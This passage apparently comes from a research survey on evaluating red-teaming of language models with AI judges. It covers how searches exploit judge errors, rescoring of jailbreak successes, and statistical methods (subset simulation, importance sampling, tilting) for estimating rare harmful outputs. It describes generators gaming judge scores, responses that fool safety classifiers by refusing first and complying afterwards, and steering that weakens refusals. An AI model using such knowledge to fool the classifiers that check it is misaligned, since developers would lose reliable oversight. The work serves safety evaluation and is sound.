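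These gates address drift towards easier topics and towards refusals that quote the request, but not lucky errors, and a generator can satisfy the word count by pasting in the right words. They also reject real successes, because the list of phrases includes ordinary words such as "never" and "illegal". The responses that fooled WildGuard refused first and complied afterwards, and the list would have excluded many of them.

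A cap on the reward stops a search from pushing the judge's score ever higher. If the reward stops rising at a soft score of 0.5, text that raises the score from 0.9 to 0.9999 gets no extra reward. However, most of a search for rare behaviour takes place far below the cap, where misleading features still increase the reward. A cap also hides useful differences between the finalists. In the earlier example, a candidate at +0.7 had an 8% chance of being real and one at +3 had a 96% chance, but with a cap at 0 they would tie. It is safer to cap the reward for training and use the original scores to decide what to check.

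Some behaviours leave evidence that a program can verify without a judge. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one AI agent to attack another and counted an attack as successful only if the state of the simulated environment confirmed it. A judge added up to 1 point for a coherent strategy, which helped because successes were rare at first. Without the judge's points, the success rate on the hardest held-out tasks fell from 67.0% to 58.5%. Text written to influence the judge could still distort training, but it could not create a false success. This approach suits attacks that make an agent misuse a tool, but it can't confirm flattery or bad advice.

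Using several judges reduces lucky errors to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If two judges' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2, the error in their average score has a standard deviation of 1.4. The luckiest of 10,000 harmless candidates then scores only −1.6, compared with +0.7 under one judge. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it scores −0.3. *Agentic Security* therefore recommends adding a judge from another provider, or a different kind of check, rather than a second prompt to the same model.

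Judges from different developers still share many mistakes. Jev confidently passed 30 harmful responses in a human-labelled set, and Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same responses. Lee and colleagues calculate that independent errors would have produced about three shared misses. Jev did not confidently flag any of the set's roughly 1,340 harmless responses as harmful, which is encouraging for adversarial search. But with so few harmless responses tested, the false alarm rate could still be one in 450, high enough for a large search to find some.

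To defend against text that acts on the judge, *Agentic Security* recommends marking off the response as data so that the judge does not treat it as an instruction. This is worth doing, but *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* found that no defence was best on robustness, ordinary accuracy and cost together. An audit like Lyu and colleagues' can show which kinds of text to block first, though the search may then just switch to another kind.

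### Judging the finalists again

Judging a candidate again works best against errors that raised its score by chance, because the search did not select for errors in the new judgment. Asking the original judge the same question again corrects only the noise between runs. Sampling new responses from the target to the same input removes errors caused by the wording of one response, but not errors shared by the whole family of responses. A judge that the search did not use can correct both kinds of error, except where it makes the same mistakes as the original judge.

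Red-TTT shows how much the measured success rate can change when a second judge scores the same responses. Hu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the same instructions as the HarmBench judge and had it rescore the final responses from their simplest generator. In each cell of the table, the first success rate comes from the HarmBench judge and the second from Gemini.

| Target | One attempt | 120 samples, no training | Red-TTT |
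|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.5% → 7.5% | 49% → 37.5% | 66% → 45.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1% → 0.5% | 27.5% → 3.5% | 47.5% → 7.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8% → 6% | 49% → 36.5% | 71.5% → 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.5% → 6.5% | 27% → 23.5% | 44% → 35.5% |

Red-TTT stayed ahead on every target, so its advantage was not just an artefact of the HarmBench judge. But its average lead over sampling without training fell from 19 points to 9.

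The drop grows with the amount of selection. With 200 behaviours for each of four targets, single attempts fell from 44 successes to 41 (7%), sampling 120 prompts fell from 305 to 202 (34%), and Red-TTT fell from 458 to 276 (40%). If Gemini were simply stricter, single attempts would probably lose a similar share, although 44 successes are too few for a precise comparison. Most of this percentage drop also appears with sampling, which involves no training. Selecting from 120 attempts therefore seems to account for more of the false successes than training the generator to raise the judge's score.

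A response that both judges accept may still be harmless. Both could mistake confident, detailed text for useful help, and this is more likely because they share the same instructions. Hu and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric that required the response to be unsafe, relevant and useful. Under this rubric, 204 of Red-TTT's 458 successes still counted, compared with 144 for sampling without training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours where several judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. In Lee and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed.

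People can catch errors that all the judges share, and a search leaves few enough responses for them to read. Reading 100 finalists at a minute each takes less than two hours, compared with weeks for the calibration checks described earlier. If a behaviour matters, it is better to collect several flagged responses than to stop at the first. If 30% of flagged responses really show the behaviour and the judges' errors are independent, ten of them will include at least one real case 97% of the time. Ten versions of the same response give much less assurance, because the judges are likely to make the same error on all of them.

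Human labels need a clear definition too. Lee and colleagues' two annotators had written guidelines but agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. No response that Jev had confidently passed was judged harmful by both annotators. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labellers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked, so a stricter definition would have left even fewer successes. Developers should therefore define the behaviour before the search and have people label the finalists without seeing their scores.

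## Can the scores tell how often the behaviour occurs?

A search deliberately changes which inputs the target receives, so its success rate doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. If 30 of a search's last 1,000 candidates succeed, the rate for users could still be very different from 3%, because they would rarely send those inputs.

A frequency only has meaning for a fixed distribution of inputs. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, defines the quantity as

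P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

Here D is the distribution of inputs, M(x) is the model's output, and C is a rule that returns 1 if the output shows the behaviour. The rule can include a judge. In ARC's example, GPT-4 reads a program and answers whether it contains bugs, and C returns 1 if the answer ends in "YES". The result is the frequency of "YES" verdicts, which matches the frequency of buggy code only if GPT-4's mistakes cancel out.

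### Averaging the scores

The simplest estimate is the average soft score over a random sample of responses. This average can be far too high if the judge's scores near zero are not calibrated. The table shows where the error comes from when 1 response in 10,000 shows the behaviour and scores 0.95, while the others score 0.001.

| Responses | Share of all responses | Soft score | Contribution to the average |
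|---|---|---|---|
| Show the behaviour | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.000095 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.001000 |
| All | 1 | | 0.001095 |

The average score is about 0.0011, which is eleven times the true rate, and 91% of it comes from harmless responses. The judge ranks these responses perfectly, so the same scores would still work for a search. A larger sample doesn't correct the estimate, because it only brings the average closer to 0.0011.

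Comparisons between two versions of a target can mislead too. If a developer halves the true rate, the average score falls by only 4%. If the new version writes longer refusals and their score rises from 0.001 to 0.0011, the average rises about as much as it would if the behaviour had become twice as common.

One could try to subtract the harmless part. If s̄ is the overall average, s̄₀ the average for harmless responses and s̄₁ the average for real instances, the true rate is

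(s̄ − s̄₀) / (s̄₁ − s̄₀)

With the exact values, the formula gives a rate of 0.0001. But it gives 0.0002 if the estimate of s̄₀ is 10% too low, and a negative rate if the estimate is 10% too high. Counting only scores above 0.5 removes the small contributions from harmless responses, but not the false "yes" verdicts, which can easily outnumber the correct ones.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation uses the score only to set a series of rising thresholds. Engineers have used it for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail, and it is a close relative of the adaptive multilevel splitting described earlier. A typical version works like this:

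1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the fixed distribution and score the target's responses.
2. Keep the 100 inputs with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the inputs reach the final threshold, which defines the behaviour.
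5. Multiply the fractions that passed each threshold.

If k steps each keep a tenth and n of the last N inputs reach the final threshold, the estimate is

0.1^k × n/N

For example, three steps of 0.1 and a final fraction of 0.3 multiply to give 0.0003. This takes 3,700 evaluations: 1,000 at the start and 900 more for each of the three steps. The same number of direct samples would contain only about one instance of the behaviour.

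This method differs from an ordinary search in its third step, where the rule for accepting changes also keeps common inputs more common than rare ones, in the same proportions as in the original distribution. A search that only favours high scores has no such rule, so nobody can turn its success rate into a probability.

The rising thresholds depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't require calibration, and saturation alone does no harm.

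Tied scores can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose an interface returns a probability of "yes" for only 60 of 1,000 responses, and the program gives the other 940 a score of 0. The threshold for the top tenth is then 0. Every response passes it, but the program still multiplies by 0.1, so the estimate is ten times too low. Requiring a score above 0 and recording the true fraction, 0.06, corrects the arithmetic. If all 1,000 responses tie, no threshold can separate them and the method cannot continue.

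A judge that makes mistakes at the final threshold changes what the method counts. Let the true rate be 0.0001 again, and let the judge answer "yes" to 90% of real instances and 0.1% of harmless responses. Even a perfect run then gives about 0.0011, which is the frequency of "yes" verdicts. People can correct this by reading some of the responses that passed:

P(behaviour) = P("yes") × precision / recall

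Precision is about 8% here, so reading 100 of the final responses would turn up about eight real instances. Finding eight by reading at random would take about 80,000 responses. Many of the final responses descend from the same few ancestors, though, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 independent ones. Recall, or sensitivity, is 90%, but it has to be estimated from other data because the final group doesn't include the real instances that the judge missed.

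If the judge makes mistakes at the lower thresholds, the estimate can miss part of the behaviour. Suppose a target gives dangerous advice in two unrelated situations, and the judge gives low scores to the near misses in one of them. The early thresholds may discard every input from that situation, so the estimate covers only the other one.

### RareTrap

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) applies subset simulation to 12 language models with a program called RareTrap. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of either the target model or another model. This fixes the distribution of prompts, but the prompts may not make sense.

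RareTrap looked for very long responses, usually at least 20,000 tokens, and for responses that repeat the same short sequences almost without variation. Instead of using a judge's probabilities as scores, a program counts the tokens or the distinct sequences of two, three and four tokens. These counts are exact, so the problems of calibration and judge exploitation don't arise. A 645-token response is certainly longer than a 440-token one, whereas a judge might score one refusal above another because of its topic or wording.

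If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour, RareTrap stopped after those 200 evaluations and reported the fraction that did, without using subset simulation. This happened in 16 of 40 tests on open-weight models. The rarer cases took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. For Qwen3-14B, the length thresholds rose from 440 tokens to 645 and then to 20,000. Multiplying the fractions for the three thresholds (0.1, 0.1 and 0.331) gave an estimate of 0.0033. The lowest estimate was 0.00023, for responses of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

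Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four of their settings. In each, the average of five RareTrap runs fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling, which is good evidence that the method works at the probabilities they checked. Their program doesn't correct for ties, which can occur because lengths are whole numbers and different random numbers can produce the same prompt.

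The estimates depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Taking the vocabulary from a different model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

### Subset simulation with a judge

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used subset simulation with a judge. An attacker model held 20-turn, PAIR-style conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. The judge, Llama Guard 3, scored each response by the probability it assigned to "unsafe" as its own first output token, and a score above 0.80 counted as a jailbreak.

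Wang and colleagues used this probability to define the behaviour, but they set the rising thresholds using the judge's internal activations. They compressed each response's activations to 64 numbers, then measured how far the response lay along the direction in which responses varied most. Passing the final threshold on this scale is not the same as being a jailbreak, so they applied the correction for precision and recall.

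The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the two agree within that uncertainty, but the estimates may not be accurate to 2.6%. The labels came from applying a 0.80 threshold to Llama Guard's scores, so the study estimates how often Llama Guard would classify a response as unsafe, even if that classification is wrong.

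The jailbreaks were rare only because of an assumption about who uses the model. Between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded at a given turn. Wang and colleagues multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as 1 in 1,000, and treated everyone else's contribution as negligible. They also worked out how quickly this assumption can fail. If η is the share of attackers, b the chance that an ordinary response passes the threshold and h the chance that a response to an attack does, the estimate is too high by a relative error of

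((1 − η) / η) × (b / h)

When η is 0.001, the estimate doubles if ordinary responses pass the threshold one-thousandth as often as responses to attacks do. This is the same problem as in the averaging example.

A score that separates the two groups well on average can still let too many harmless responses through. The table compares four ways of drawing a line through the compressed activations. Separation is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average jailbreak and the average harmless response.

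| Direction used for the score | Separation | Mean error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest variation among responses | 1.51 | 2.6% |
| From the average harmless response to the average jailbreak | 1.53 | 2.8% |
| Fisher's linear discriminant | 1.62 | 17% |
| Logistic regression | 1.73 | 115% |

The last two directions, which came from methods that use labels to separate the groups as well as possible, gave the worst estimates. A larger sample can't correct the error from a bad score. With another score, based on distance from the typical jailbreak, the estimates stayed at about 0.7 of the reference rate when the sample grew from 20,000 to 500,000.

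The correction for precision and recall was inaccurate on a new kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues switched to GCG-style attacks, the old correction gave 0.58 times the right value at η = 0.001. Measuring precision and recall again on the new attacks raised the result to 1.03 times the right value. Developers would therefore need new labels whenever the inputs change.

### Importance sampling

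Importance sampling draws responses from a second model that shows the behaviour more often, then corrects for the difference. If p is the target's distribution over responses, q the second model's, and h(y) is 1 when response y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the estimate from N samples of q is

(1/N) Σ h(y_i) · p(y_i | x) / q(y_i | x)

Importance sampling weights each response by the ratio p/q to estimate the probability of the behaviour. The propensity bound uses the logarithm of the same ratio to set a lower limit on that probability.

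Suppose 30 of 100 samples show the behaviour, and the target is 1,000 times less likely than the second model to write each of those 30. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimated rate is 30 × 0.001 / 100, or 0.0003.

A single false "yes" can make this estimate far too high. The weights average 1 over many samples, so the 70 harmless responses must have weights of about 1.4. If the judge wrongly flags one of them, it adds 0.014, which makes the estimate nearly 50 times too high. Replacing h with the soft score doesn't avoid the problem, because the sum then estimates the target's average soft score, which includes the scores of harmless responses.

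Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a target complies with a single harmful request. They made the second model by steering the target, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations. The pattern they used weakens refusals. Stronger steering produces more harmful responses but also moves the second model further from the target, which makes the weights more uneven. They therefore chose the strength automatically, and could switch back to the unsteered target after the first few tokens of a response.

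The judge gave each response one of five scores from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. In a preliminary test with 313 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them under greedy decoding, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples. Importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and matched its rates. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge.

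This comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because 10,000 direct samples will usually contain no instance of anything much rarer than 1 in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10^−12, but for the most harmful of 25 rewordings it was 0.0015. A frequency measured on one wording is therefore a poor guide to the frequency on others. Angell and colleagues also name the judge as a possible source of error. Their method requires access to the target's weights.

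If none of the samples shows the behaviour, importance sampling estimates its probability as 0. Parulekar and Liu report that this often happened when researchers used it to search for inputs that produce very rare tokens. ARC tested an alternative that needs no successful example. It divides each of the target's activations on n inputs into two parts and recombines the parts into n² artificial activations, some of which may produce the rare token. Importance sampling was more accurate in ARC's tests. The recombination method is the older method that Parulekar and Liu compared with splitting. They attribute its overestimates to treating the two parts as independent when they may not be.

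### A role for the soft score

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe a way to sample rare responses without a second model. They tilt the target's own distribution towards responses with extreme values of some score φ:

p_λ(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−λφ(y))

The number λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt. To sample from the tilted distribution, a program cuts a response at a random point, lets the target write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to its score. Dorman and colleagues ran this procedure at several strengths and combined the results using weights that undo the tilt.

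One test of tilting estimated how often a very small model trained to write children's stories produces text that is hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each method, tilting produced text far too rare to appear in the direct samples. Some of the estimates for the rarest text changed by nearly their own size when all the sampling steps were used instead of half, so they are probably right only to the nearest order of magnitude.

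Readability, like length, can be measured exactly. But Dorman and colleagues distinguish the score that guides the sampling from the property whose frequency one wants to know, which can be different. They add that a property that is almost always absent needs a smooth substitute, such as a reward model's score, to guide the sampling.

A soft score could supply φ. If φ is the log-odds of the soft score and λ is −1, the tilt makes a response with a score of 0.01 about ten times more common relative to one with a score of 0.001. People or a more reliable judge would then decide which sampled responses show the behaviour. Because the weights undo the tilt, a miscalibrated soft score would make the sampling less efficient but wouldn't change the value that the estimate approaches as samples accumulate. The main danger is a real instance with a very low soft score. The tilted samples would seldom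 include it, and when they did, its large weight would make the estimate jump.

### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst of many future inputs will be from a much smaller test. They use the target's elicitation probability, defined earlier, not a judge's probability of "yes".

In most of their experiments, they approximated it with the target's own token probabilities. For 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they calculated the probability that the target would write a specific sentence of instructions, or a key word within that sentence. This takes one pass through the target per input. They also sampled responses repeatedly and counted how many contained the key word, which is closer to measuring how often the behaviour occurs but takes much more compute.

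They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the largest scores

log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten largest scores in the test and extend it. Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −log p for the worst input by the same factor. For example, if the worst input in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.001, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives 0.006 for the worst in 10,000 and 0.02 for the worst in 100,000.

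When tests of 100 to 1,000 inputs were used to forecast the worst input among 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the inputs. The line depends on only ten inputs, so a different test set can change the forecast considerably. The method also assumes that the test inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution.

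Angell and colleagues consider the fixed sentence a limitation, since a target can give harmful instructions in many other words. They suggest using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities instead. Soft scores would be a poor replacement because the ten largest in a test are the ones most likely to be inflated by the judge's errors, and a line fitted to them could forecast the size of those errors.
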